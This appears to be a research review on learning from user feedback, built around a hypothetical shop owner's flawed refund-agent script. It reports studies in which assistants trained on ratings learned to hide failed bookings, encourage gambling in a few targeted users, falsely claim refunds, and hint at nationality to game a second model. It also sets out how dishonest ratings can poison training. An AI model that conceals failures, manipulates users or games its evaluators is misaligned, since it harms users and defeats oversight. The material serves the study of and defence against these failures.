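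Researchers can learn a good deal about what went wrong from users' complaints. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), dissatisfied users mostly wanted a revision or had found a factual error. Liu and colleagues found that users weren't mainly complaining about refusals, which made up less than 3% of the model's replies whether or not a complaint followed. Praise was less reliable. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused.

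The team then tested whether complaints could improve training. They used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write new replies to the original requests. In one version, its input also included the user's complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new replies and used GPT-4 to score the models' answers on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. The table shows the results for WildChat.

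| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, using KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

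Showing the complaint to the stronger model gave the best results on short questions but much worse results on complex requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow precise instructions less closely. Requests for agents tend to be long and specific, so the WildBench results are probably more relevant here.

### What model judges miss

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the fault lies in how researchers evaluate feedback. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model damage each answer in four ways. One way was to delete a crucial detail. For example, a database command for deleting inactive users lost the condition limiting it to them, so it would delete every user. The refund script's missing limit is the same kind of flaw.

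Next, a model revised each damaged answer with or without a simulated user comment explaining the fix. The comment raised the share of repaired answers from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. On 1,000 real user comments, the share rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

A separate model then compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. For the large model's revisions of damaged answers, it preferred the one written without feedback in 38% of comparisons and the one written with feedback in 27%, and the rest were ties. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault, the separate model chose it 55% of the time, and 34% of the time on real conversations. Improvements in style seemed to skew its choices.

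The damaged answers provide stronger evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong with each one. For real conversations, the test was whether the revision did what the user had asked, which favours a model that has read the request. Human checks also agreed only weakly with the automated verdicts on these conversations.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about why replies written with feedback lose comparisons. Liu and colleagues also found that an automated scorer preferred replies written without the complaint, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues have good evidence that such scorers can miss real repairs. But this bias doesn't easily explain Liu and colleagues' training results, in which the same GPT-4 judge rewarded the use of complaints on one benchmark and penalised it on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and didn't train any models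 on the feedback.

A comment that helps repair one answer can make a model worse for other users if it is trained on that comment. When someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback is useful, but a model trained to give everyone vegan recipes would be worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such personal preferences, and it judged only 48% of real comments relevant to everyone who asked the same question. Liu and colleagues used no such filter. Together, the studies suggest that users supply information that models lack, but that using it in training requires working out which comments apply to other people.

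### Using the next message as hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the labels altogether. Their method gives the model the conversation again, this time with the user's next message added as a hint, and checks how this changes the probability of each token, or piece of text, in the original reply:

$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

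where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ without the hint and $q_i$ is its probability with it. If the hint makes a token less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training discourages that token. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, receives "YES, water is wet", and objects to the extra words. Training can then penalise the extra words without penalising "YES", which a thumbs-down under KTO can't do. When the next message is unrelated, the values are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

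The team trained four small models on 14,000 conversations. Qwen3-8B's score on a test of instruction following rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on hard prompts, mainly mathematics and coding, rose from 14.0 to 15.5. When the team used a random sample of WildChat conversations instead of the feedback-rich ones, the hard-prompt score fell slightly, to 13.4. The gains are modest, and the team warns that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

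If the shop owner wrote "It refunded £900 without asking me", this method might penalise the exact point where the script issues a refund without first checking the amount. But the method applies each message to the reply immediately before it, and in these experiments the model saw only the last five earlier messages. If the script was forty messages back, the method would apply her complaint to the wrong reply.

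### Noise that averages out and bias that doesn't

More data can correct some errors in feedback but not others. Suppose $n$ people judge a reply, and each judgement contains an error $b$ that they all share and an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

As $n$ grows, the random part shrinks towards zero, but $b^2$ stays the same.

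Suppose script A crashes for 10% of builders and script B for 50%, and a labeller misreads 30% of their messages at random. On average, the labeller would record crashes for 34% of script A's builders and 50% of script B's, so the gap would shrink but script A would still look better. Chance would reverse the order about one time in eight with 25 builders per script, but almost never with 400.

Now suppose that both scripts run without errors, but one asks the owner to approve large refunds and the other doesn't. Builders find the approval step slightly annoying and don't yet see why they need it, so 80% rate the safer script favorably and 90% rate the riskier one favorably. With 25 ratings each, the safer script would come out ahead about one time in six, by luck. With 400 ratings each, it would almost never come out ahead, so more data would make the company more confident in the wrong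 conclusion that the riskier script is better.

A small number of biased labels can change how a reward model scores answers. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of their training set. In a safety test where refusing was right, the reward model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with this correction and 28.5% without it. But on harmless requests, the correction reduced how often it scored a helpful answer above a refusal, from 97% to 72%.

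The team also found that the same amount of data produced a better reward model when it came from ten times as many users. More users help average out individual preferences, such as one person's dislike of long answers. They wouldn't remove an opinion that nearly everyone shares, such as that a refund script is fine because it runs.

People who leave feedback may also differ from those who don't. A builder may close the chat because the script works or because they have given up. Collecting more messages from the people who stay doesn't reveal what the others thought.

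### Polite thanks for failed work

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested a small model that learned from feedback every night. In one set of experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped for simulated customers in an online store. A second model used the customers' reactions to select which attempts to train on. An early version wrongly counted messages like "thank you so much for trying" as signs of success. In three of five runs, the shopping model learned from one to three such messages on the first night and then almost stopped buying anything.

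A stricter reader, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, misread 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs then scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by a model trained on true outcomes. By day 60, these four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. The cause is unknown, but the runs were learning from only about two attempts a day.

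Interpreting replies more accurately didn't help when the customers themselves were mistaken. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had changed a booking or order, so they thanked the agent even when it had failed. As a result, 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures. After training on them, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the completion rate, to 13%, so mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline.

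The customer-service test used only simulated customers, tiny models, and three runs per condition, but the failure closely resembles the shop owner's first thumbs-up. Kongsilp suggests that delayed consequences, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, could reveal outcomes that users couldn't see at the time. Late ratings would also reveal such outcomes.

### Why people explain so little

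For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about giving feedback to chatbots. Some found it hard to put a problem into words or to check whether an answer was right. One described checking as "more of a gut check". When a conversation went badly, people often repeated the request, started a new chat or finished the work themselves. Several inexperienced users hadn't known they could correct the chatbot.

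These habits also destroy evidence. A builder who repairs a script by hand, for example, leaves no complaint in the conversation.

The researchers then had 20 people complete one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a modified interface that let them attach comments to particular passages and had the model ask questions when their feedback was vague. With the modified interface, 91% of feedback messages specified what to change, compared with 66% with ChatGPT, and the average length was 585 characters instead of 242. The messages weren't significantly clearer, though, and some participants found the process more tiring. A user who returns after their agent has caused a loss might also benefit from such questions, but the study covered only writing and immediate feedback.

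Companies could also try to learn from people who write nothing. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read replies. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting their preferences from 55% to 64%. But tracking the shop owner's gaze couldn't have revealed the missing refund limit, because she hadn't noticed it was missing.

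### "It broke"

Suppose the owner returns after three weeks and types only "it broke". In a new chat, the labelling methods above would ignore this message, because they look for feedback only after the model's first reply. In the old chat, they would attach it to the model's last reply, which may not be the one with the script.

Even when "it broke" is matched to the right reply, it doesn't identify the cause. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested similarly vague comments on their damaged answers. The large model repaired 86% of the answers without a comment, 90% when told only that something was wrong, 93% when told what the problem was, and 96% when told how to fix it. The small model's rates were 49%, 60%, 66% and 81%. So a bare complaint has some value, but every answer in that experiment contained the fault, whereas the original script may not contain the fault that a user reports after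 three weeks of use.

| Possible cause | What the owner might see | Useful lesson for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The script never had a refund limit | Money is missing, but the script still runs | Add an approval step |
| She deleted the limit while editing | Money is missing, but the script still runs | Explain why the limit matters |
| The payment service changed | Refunds stop with an error | Detect failures and alert the owner |
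| A new model now reads the inbox | Similar complaints get different decisions | Test the agent before changing models |

The first two causes produce the same symptom, so even "money is missing" wouldn't show whether the original reply deserved a thumbs-down.

Whether more complaints would help depends on how the mistaken ones are distributed. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 builders use a script with an approval step and 1,000 use one without. Outside changes stop 5% of each group's agents, and another 1% of the second group lose money through excessive refunds. If all the affected builders write "it broke", the safer script gets 50 complaints and the riskier one 60. Because the noise from outside failures affects both scripts equally, the difference would become clear with enough builders.

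But the approval step might depend on an email service that can also fail. If outside changes stop 8% of the agents with an approval step, the safer script gets 80 complaints and the riskier one still gets 60. Training on these labels would discourage the approval step, no matter how many builders took part.

The company could separate many of these cases by asking whether the script still runs, what the owner expected it to do, and what has changed since it last worked. It could also take the script saved in the original conversation and run it with a test payment account. If that version sends an oversized refund without asking for approval, the flaw was there from the start.

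## Models that game users, and users who game models

Training on ratings can teach a model to control what users see before they rate it. Collecting ratings later should make it harder for a model to mislead users, but it should also make it easier for users to mislead the company. A user who types "it broke" is reporting honestly, but some users may rate dishonestly in order to change the model.

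### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues (ICLR 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to earn good ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and scored each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The team ranked the conversations by score, labelled the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the assistant on both sets with KTO. They repeated this cycle with the updated assistant until the scores stopped rising.

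The experiments covered four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What earns a good rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encouragement | To encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking | Not hearing that the booking tool failed | To hide the failure |
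| Advice on an action | Help deciding whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Trying it and enjoying it | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | A view on a disputed topic | Agreement | To agree with even extreme opinions |

Llama 3 8B had already been through safety training and rarely did anything harmful at the start. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed this behaviour.

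### The booking that never happened

In one of the booking conversations, a user wants three tickets to a Broadway musical as an anniversary present for their parents. The assistant calls its booking tool, which returns a database error. The user tends to rate the assistant badly if it admits the error. But the user sees only the chat, so a false claim that the tickets are booked is rated as highly as a real booking. Training on these ratings makes the false claim more likely.

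The assistant also learned to hide the failure in less obvious ways. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if the tool had never run, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The same thing could happen when someone builds an agent. Suppose the shop owner's chat assistant can run code, and she asks it to test the refund script against a dishonest customer, but the test crashes. If the assistant falsely told her, "I tested it, and it asked for your approval," she would immediately rate that higher than an error report, and she would then connect the script to her payment account.

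Models without this kind of training also misreport failures, but mostly because they don't recognise them. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that always returned unusable data. With a typical set of instructions for a deployed agent, it misreported what had happened in 14.1% of cases. It never did so when the tool returned an explicit error, but the rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success with the requested value blanked out. Requiring the model to declare whether retrieval had worked before it answered cut the overall rate to 0.87%. The booking assistant, by contrast, received an explicit error message and learned to conceal it, so clearer error messages wouldn't correct its behaviour.

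More recent agents often claim success after failing. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Agents claimed success in almost half of their failures on airline and retail tasks. One told a customer that it had refunded $686, but the database had no record of this. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system, agents made false claims in only 3% of failures. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, and Advani doesn't test whether training on ratings caused the false claims. Still, the results show that a user who sees only the agent's closing message often has no reason to complain.

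### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a chatbot about a gambling problem probably don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only some users were *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could get good ratings from them. The assistant could see notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else suitable advice.

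In another version, the notes didn't describe gullibility, and gameable users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue. The assistant still learned to use that difference.

How the team chose its training examples helps explain how so few users could matter. Only one conversation in sixteen, about 6%, counted as a thumbs-up, so users who accounted for 2% of conversations could supply nearly a third of the thumbs-ups if they gave the highest scores. Real ratings may have a similar bias, since people with strong reactions are probably more likely to rate a conversation.

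Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. If the assistant misbehaves with one user in fifty, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no misbehaviour ($0.98^{50}$). Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed after training. A more specific test might work better, at least for concealed failures. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives models a fixed record of a failed tool call and scores only how faithfully they report it.

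### Safeguards that moved the problem

The team tried adding standard safety examples to each round of training. In therapy conversations, this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on the public tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking setting, this filter had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception. The assistant no longer learned to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the assistant still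 learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions other remedies that later researchers have tried, such as rewards aimed specifically at deception and signals from models monitoring themselves.

### How far the results reach

These experiments show what training on flawed ratings can produce, but not how often it happens in real products. The booking tool failed every time, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which left an honest assistant with little to offer. A real assistant could suggest trying again later and might get a decent rating for it. The users were language models following written instructions, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. Except in the runs with added safety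 data, the training had no competing reward for accuracy or safety, unlike the training of production systems at Meta and OpenAI.

A follow-up with simulated users found a much smaller effect. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 therapy conversations while varying the share of simulated users with biased views. With no biased users, the trained model behaved deceptively on 27.9% of a separate test. With 10% biased users, the rate was 31.1% under KTO and 30.5% when the model imitated the best-rated conversations. The detailed results suggest the test had about 180 questions, so a rise of three points is five or six answers and could easily be chance. When all the users were biased, the rate rose to 36.5% with imitation and 32.2% with KTO. Hu and colleagues describe a study with real users as the natural next step.

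Williams and colleagues also drew support from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Wen and Zhong's team concluded that training on human feedback had made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks.

That evidence is now disputed, including by Micah Carroll, who co-led the experiments with simulated users. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In one task, the model had to answer questions about a story, but the code cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model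 and made a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They retested only this setup and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on user ratings creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in real products. Their fix also suggests why late ratings might help. A judge has to read the story to reward correct answers rather than just persuasive arguments. Similarly, the shop owner doesn't have the information she needs until she reads her bank statement.

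### When users are the ones gaming

*Feedback poisoning* means giving dishonest ratings to change how a model trained on them behaves. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could do this. Such a user can write messages and rate the model's replies, but can't edit the replies or the training data. Most earlier research had given the attacker more access.

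The team built datasets of 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them poisoned, and used them to train small open models of about 7 billion parameters with KTO. In one experiment, the poisoned ratings favoured code that skips a routine security check when connecting to another service. After training, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of its open-ended answers. Its score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary capability check would not have revealed the damage.

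Invented facts were much harder to plant. The model chose a false statement about a made-up animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before training. On open questions, however, it generally answered as it had before training. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the false claim. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to override a fact it has learned. This is worrying for agent-building because models already tend to leave out safeguards.

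The effect was also much weaker under Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The rate was 11% on multiple-choice questions about the invented animal and 5% on open-ended ones. The 11% is far below the 65% under KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable.

A few dishonest ratings can influence a model even when honest ones far outnumber them. In a multiple-choice test about false financial news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% with no poisoning. Nobody knows whether this would hold for a dataset as large as Meta's million examples. The experiment put every poisoned rating straight into training, whereas a company might remove many of them first. The defences of commercial systems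 are unknown. Hillel and colleagues say they have contacted major providers about the problem.

A rating also doesn't show what the user intended by it. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for answers it should have refused. Those users may simply have been pleased, but a company that trained on their praise would be encouraging the same behaviour an attacker might want.

### What a later rating changes for the model

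A false booking report fails as soon as the traveller arrives at the hotel and finds no room. Whether this discovery changes what the model learns depends on how many travellers come back to report it, and on how much weight the company gives their ratings. Let $u_F$ be the share of immediate ratings that are thumbs-up when the assistant falsely reports a booking, and $u_H$ the share when it honestly admits the error. For each immediate rating of a false report, let $\rho$ late thumbs-downs arrive, each counting $w$ times as much. A reward model that learns the weighted average will still prefer the false report as long as

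$$\frac{u_F}{1+w\rho} > u_H.$$

If false reports get 90% thumbs-up and honest ones 30%, late ratings reverse the preference for false reports once $w\rho$ exceeds 2, where $w$ is the weight on each late rating and $\rho$ is the number of late ratings per immediate one. A stranded traveller is almost certain to notice the problem and know which assistant caused it. At the return and rating rates from the refund example, $\rho$ would then be 10, so any weight above 0.2 would be enough. A fault like the shop owner's is harder to notice and trace, which lowers $\rho$ to 0.9 and raises the required weight to about 2.2.

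They would do less about the assistant that talks people out of booking, because a traveller who stays at home never finds out that it failed and may even be grateful for the advice.

The advice experiment also shows that a rating given after the first consequences can still come before the serious ones. Its simulated users kept rating replies after deciding whether to take the risky action, and those who took it had a good experience, so training rewarded the assistant for encouraging users to take it. Similarly, an agent with no refund limit might save its owner an hour a day for months before anyone exploits it.

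Training on later ratings also rewards an assistant for anything that keeps users content until they rate it. An assistant could learn to say beforehand that missing money usually means dishonest customers, which would make the owner less likely to blame the script. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on longer conversations improve. Their own attempts at this, with up to ten steps, were too unstable to produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training on short conversations.

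### Checking what happened outside the chat

When someone rates a reply immediately, the company usually has everything the user was reacting to. A late report may depend on events the company never saw. If the owner writes that her agent gave away £3,000, the company can confirm that the conversation produced a refund script. It can't see whether she ran the script, what she changed before running it, or whether any money went missing.

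A user who reports that her agent caused harm could send her bank statement and the agent's logs as proof. But these may contain her customers' names and payment details, and a dishonest user could forge them. A company that demanded such proof would probably lose many honest reports, since users have little to gain from sending it.

For training, though, the company mainly needs to know whether the script was faulty, not whether she lost £3,000. It could find out by running the stored script with a test account. A false story about a loss would do no harm if the fault is real.

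This check works less well when someone complains about a safeguard. A person who wants refund agents to be easier to cheat could claim that the approval step drove customers away, and some honest builders will make the same complaint. The check would show that the approval step works as designed, but not whether it drove anyone away. The company would have to decide whether the protection is worth the inconvenience, and it couldn't settle that by counting complaints.

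### Defences and their cost to honest reporters

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from each account can be used in training. The insecure-code experiment used 200 poisoned ratings. With a limit of five a month, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit that many in one month. Most honest builders would never reach the limit. But a freelancer who discovered the same missing safeguard in 30 clients' scripts would need six months to report them all. An exception for late ratings would help the freelancer, but it would also give attackers a way around the limit.

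Companies could also give more weight to people whose past ratings have proved reliable. Someone returning after a loss may never have rated anything before, so this would give the least weight to many of the most useful reports. If reliability means agreeing with other users, it would also penalise the owner for being the first to find a fault in something everyone else had approved. An attacker could build a good record by rating ordinary replies honestly for a while. Companies would also have to keep ratings linked to accounts, and Anthropic says it removes that link before using feedback.

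Requiring several independent reports of the same fault is stricter still. In the refund example, each kind of fault got 0.9 correct late ratings on average. If they arrive independently, the chance that a given kind gets at least two is

$$1 - e^{-0.9}(1+0.9) \approx 23\%.$$

A rule requiring just two reports would ignore about three-quarters of the types of fault, and an attacker with several accounts could easily satisfy it. Evidence from a test run corroborates a report better than a second complaint does.

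Automated screening is cheap, but a model that only reads the conversation can make the same mistake as the user. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had finished their tasks. Given one false success and one real success, even the best setup rated the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A much simpler program that learned from word patterns reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen, though it needed training examples with known outcomes. Mathematical guarantees are another possibility. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies how to certify that learning will withstand an attacker who adapts as new data arrives, and tests the approach on helpfulness ratings. The test used a simple linear reward model, so the result doesn't yet protect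 a large chatbot.

Reviewing ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by hand takes a lot of labor, but late ratings are few enough to manage. In the refund example, a million agent-building conversations produced 39 late ratings, nine of which were correct. At half an hour each, checking them all would take about 20 hours. If an attacker added 200 false ratings, the work would grow to about 120 hours and the share of correct ratings would fall from 23% to 4%. Honest users would wait longer for a review. The review would also expose their private conversations to a stranger.

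Reviewers also disagree with one another. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies from Meta's social chatbots. When they scored a reward model against a single annotator's choices, training seemed to make almost no difference. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised the model's accuracy from about 67% to 71%. The annotators were judging how engaging a reply was, which is more subjective than whether a script has a refund limit. Even so, a company would need more than one reviewer on at least a sample of reports to know how reliable its review is.

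If the company trains only on faults that reviewers have reproduced, most false reports will waste staff time without changing the model. Reviewers will also fail to reproduce some real faults. Anthropic, for example, could not at first reproduce in its tests the problems that Claude Code users reported.

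## Rating advice after its outcome is known

The best evidence for late ratings comes from an experiment that simulated the outcomes of advice instead of waiting for them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping chatbots on ratings that simulated customers gave as soon as a conversation ended, and others on ratings that the customers gave after finding out what they had bought. The Princeton team calls the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, because the evaluator sees a simulated outcome of the advice before giving a rating. Real people who shopped with the chatbots liked both kinds about equally at first, but those who used the hindsight-trained one made much better purchases.

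### Foresight and hindsight value

Someone who rates advice before acting on it is rating a forecast. The *foresight value* of a reply is the benefit the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is the average benefit when the outcome comes from a model of the world that hasn't read the conversation. In simplified notation, let $y$ be the reply, $a$ what the user does after reading it, $o$ the outcome, and $U$ the benefit to the user. Then

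$$F(y) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim b(\cdot \mid a,\, y)}\big[U(a,o)\big], \qquad H(y) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim W(\cdot \mid a)}\big[U(a,o)\big],$$

where $b$ is the user's belief about what will happen and $W$ is the world model. The reply affects $F$ in two ways, by changing what the user does and what they expect to come of it. It affects $H$ only by changing what the user does. An assistant can therefore raise $F$ by making users too optimistic, but it can raise $H$ only by leading them to better decisions.

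Liang and colleagues score how much a purchase benefits the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. A suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Two sets have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, and the listing for a third, at $1,010, doesn't give a resolution. The $1,438 set scores 1 and the $1,860 set scores 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. If the set turns out not to have 8K, that purchase scores −1.

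The incentive to mislead is greatest when the shop has nothing suitable. If the chatbot says so, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If a false claim instead leaves the customer 95% sure of having found the cheapest 8K TV, the foresight value is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90$, but the hindsight value is −1. Training therefore favors the honest answer only if it uses the hindsight value.

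### What the chatbots learned

The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the outcomes, and compared pairs of conversations to decide which shop had given better service. The team collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. The chatbot could see a table of facts about three options in every conversation, but the customer had to ask for those facts.

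When the Llama-2-7B shopping chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers gave it an average of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their purchases scored −0.71 on average, so they would have done better to buy nothing. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings, its average rating was only 0.41, but purchases scored 0.18.

The team then recruited 200 people online and gave each one shopping task with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants asked about a required feature or the price, received replies the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, then rated it again after buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item, which the team used to measure regret.

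| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per chatbot, the difference of 0.05 in immediate ratings could easily be due to chance, so a company comparing the two chatbots by those ratings would have found no clear difference. The difference of 1.06 in later ratings has a 95% margin of error of about 0.37, but the real uncertainty is larger because the study used only ten shopping scenarios.

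People in this study judged the finished chatbots, but a model gave all the training feedback. To check that model, the team had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority's every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish much, since a judge that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still match it on all ten about one time in nine. *Machine Bullshit (2025)* reports that training on immediate ratings makes models more indifferent to the truth, but it isn't an independent replication because it tested the Princeton team's own models.

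### Where the incentive argument could fail

The argument holds only if the assistant's words affect the simulated outcome only through the user's decision. This is easy to arrange in a shop, because no reply can change a television's resolution. But when someone asks for an agent, the reply is the agent's script, and the simulation has to run it, so the outcome depends directly on the assistant's text.

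*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed how training can exploit this. In one experiment at Google DeepMind, a model rewrote loan applications as summaries that left out the applicant's nationality, and a second model, which training did not change, accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. They rewarded the first model according to the second model's decisions. The first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the second model's decisions came to depend on nationality although no summary mentioned it.

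Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose rewarding each step by how useful an overseer expects it to be, without looking at the real outcome. They argue that this would be safer than hindsight feedback for future models that outperform people. But they acknowledge that their method can't stop a model from flattering users in a single reply, and they don't recommend it for current systems. Which approach is safer depends on whether a model can more easily fool the overseer or game the measure of the outcome. The shop owner's forecast was poor, but an experienced engineer could have read her script and predicted the losses.

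Errors in the world model may matter less for honesty. Liang and colleagues argue that if the errors don't depend on what the assistant wrote, the assistant has no reason to mislead anyone about them. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, the average purchase still scored 0.12, compared with 0.18 before. But the refund script would get full marks in a simulated shop whose customers never lie. Training on that outcome would teach the assistant that the script was fine, so it would give dangerous advice while being honest.

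What users learn from an outcome can be accurate but incomplete. The study's buyers learned only about the item they had bought, and people who bought nothing learned nothing new. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop sold such models at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained on hindsight recommended the $950 model as the only suitable one. The customer bought it, got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, although the purchase scored only 0.81. Similarly, a builder whose agent works may never learn that the assistant could have suggested a safer design.

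The paper also proves that ratings approach the ideal as raters see further into the future, provided that they are more likely to prefer the better outcome and more reliably so when the difference is large. If they see $N$ steps, the part they have missed can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one step, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. How far ahead is enough depends on $\gamma$. If each step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a rater who looks three weeks ahead could still be missing 80% of the largest possible difference, and one who looks a year ahead could be missing 2.5%. The benefit in the formula is also the user's own. A script that overcharged the owner's customers could score well with unlimited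 foresight, unless she cared about them.

### Conditions the experiment supplied

The Princeton study satisfied nearly all of the six conditions by design.

| Condition | Shopper in the study | Owner of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The next screen shows whether the item is suitable | She has to spot the losses on a bank statement |
| Tracing | One conversation led to one purchase | Her edits, the payment service or her customers could be to blame |
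| Returning | The second rating is part of a paid five-minute task | She has to find an old chat without being asked |
| Recording | The researchers keep both ratings | The company may not keep both ratings or their dates |
| Correct labelling | The outcome concerns the feature she asked about | A thumbs-down covers the whole script |
| Generalising | The team tested the models on other tasks | Nobody has tested this |

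The results on generalising are encouraging. After Llama-3-8B was trained only on shopping, its average score on a set of tests for made-up facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings. With hindsight, it also refused to reveal private email addresses in 71% of cases instead of 62%. But these tests mostly measure honesty and discretion. The refund script's fault was a missing safeguard that nobody had requested, not a false statement, and a model can become more truthful without becoming better at anticipating what a builder will need.

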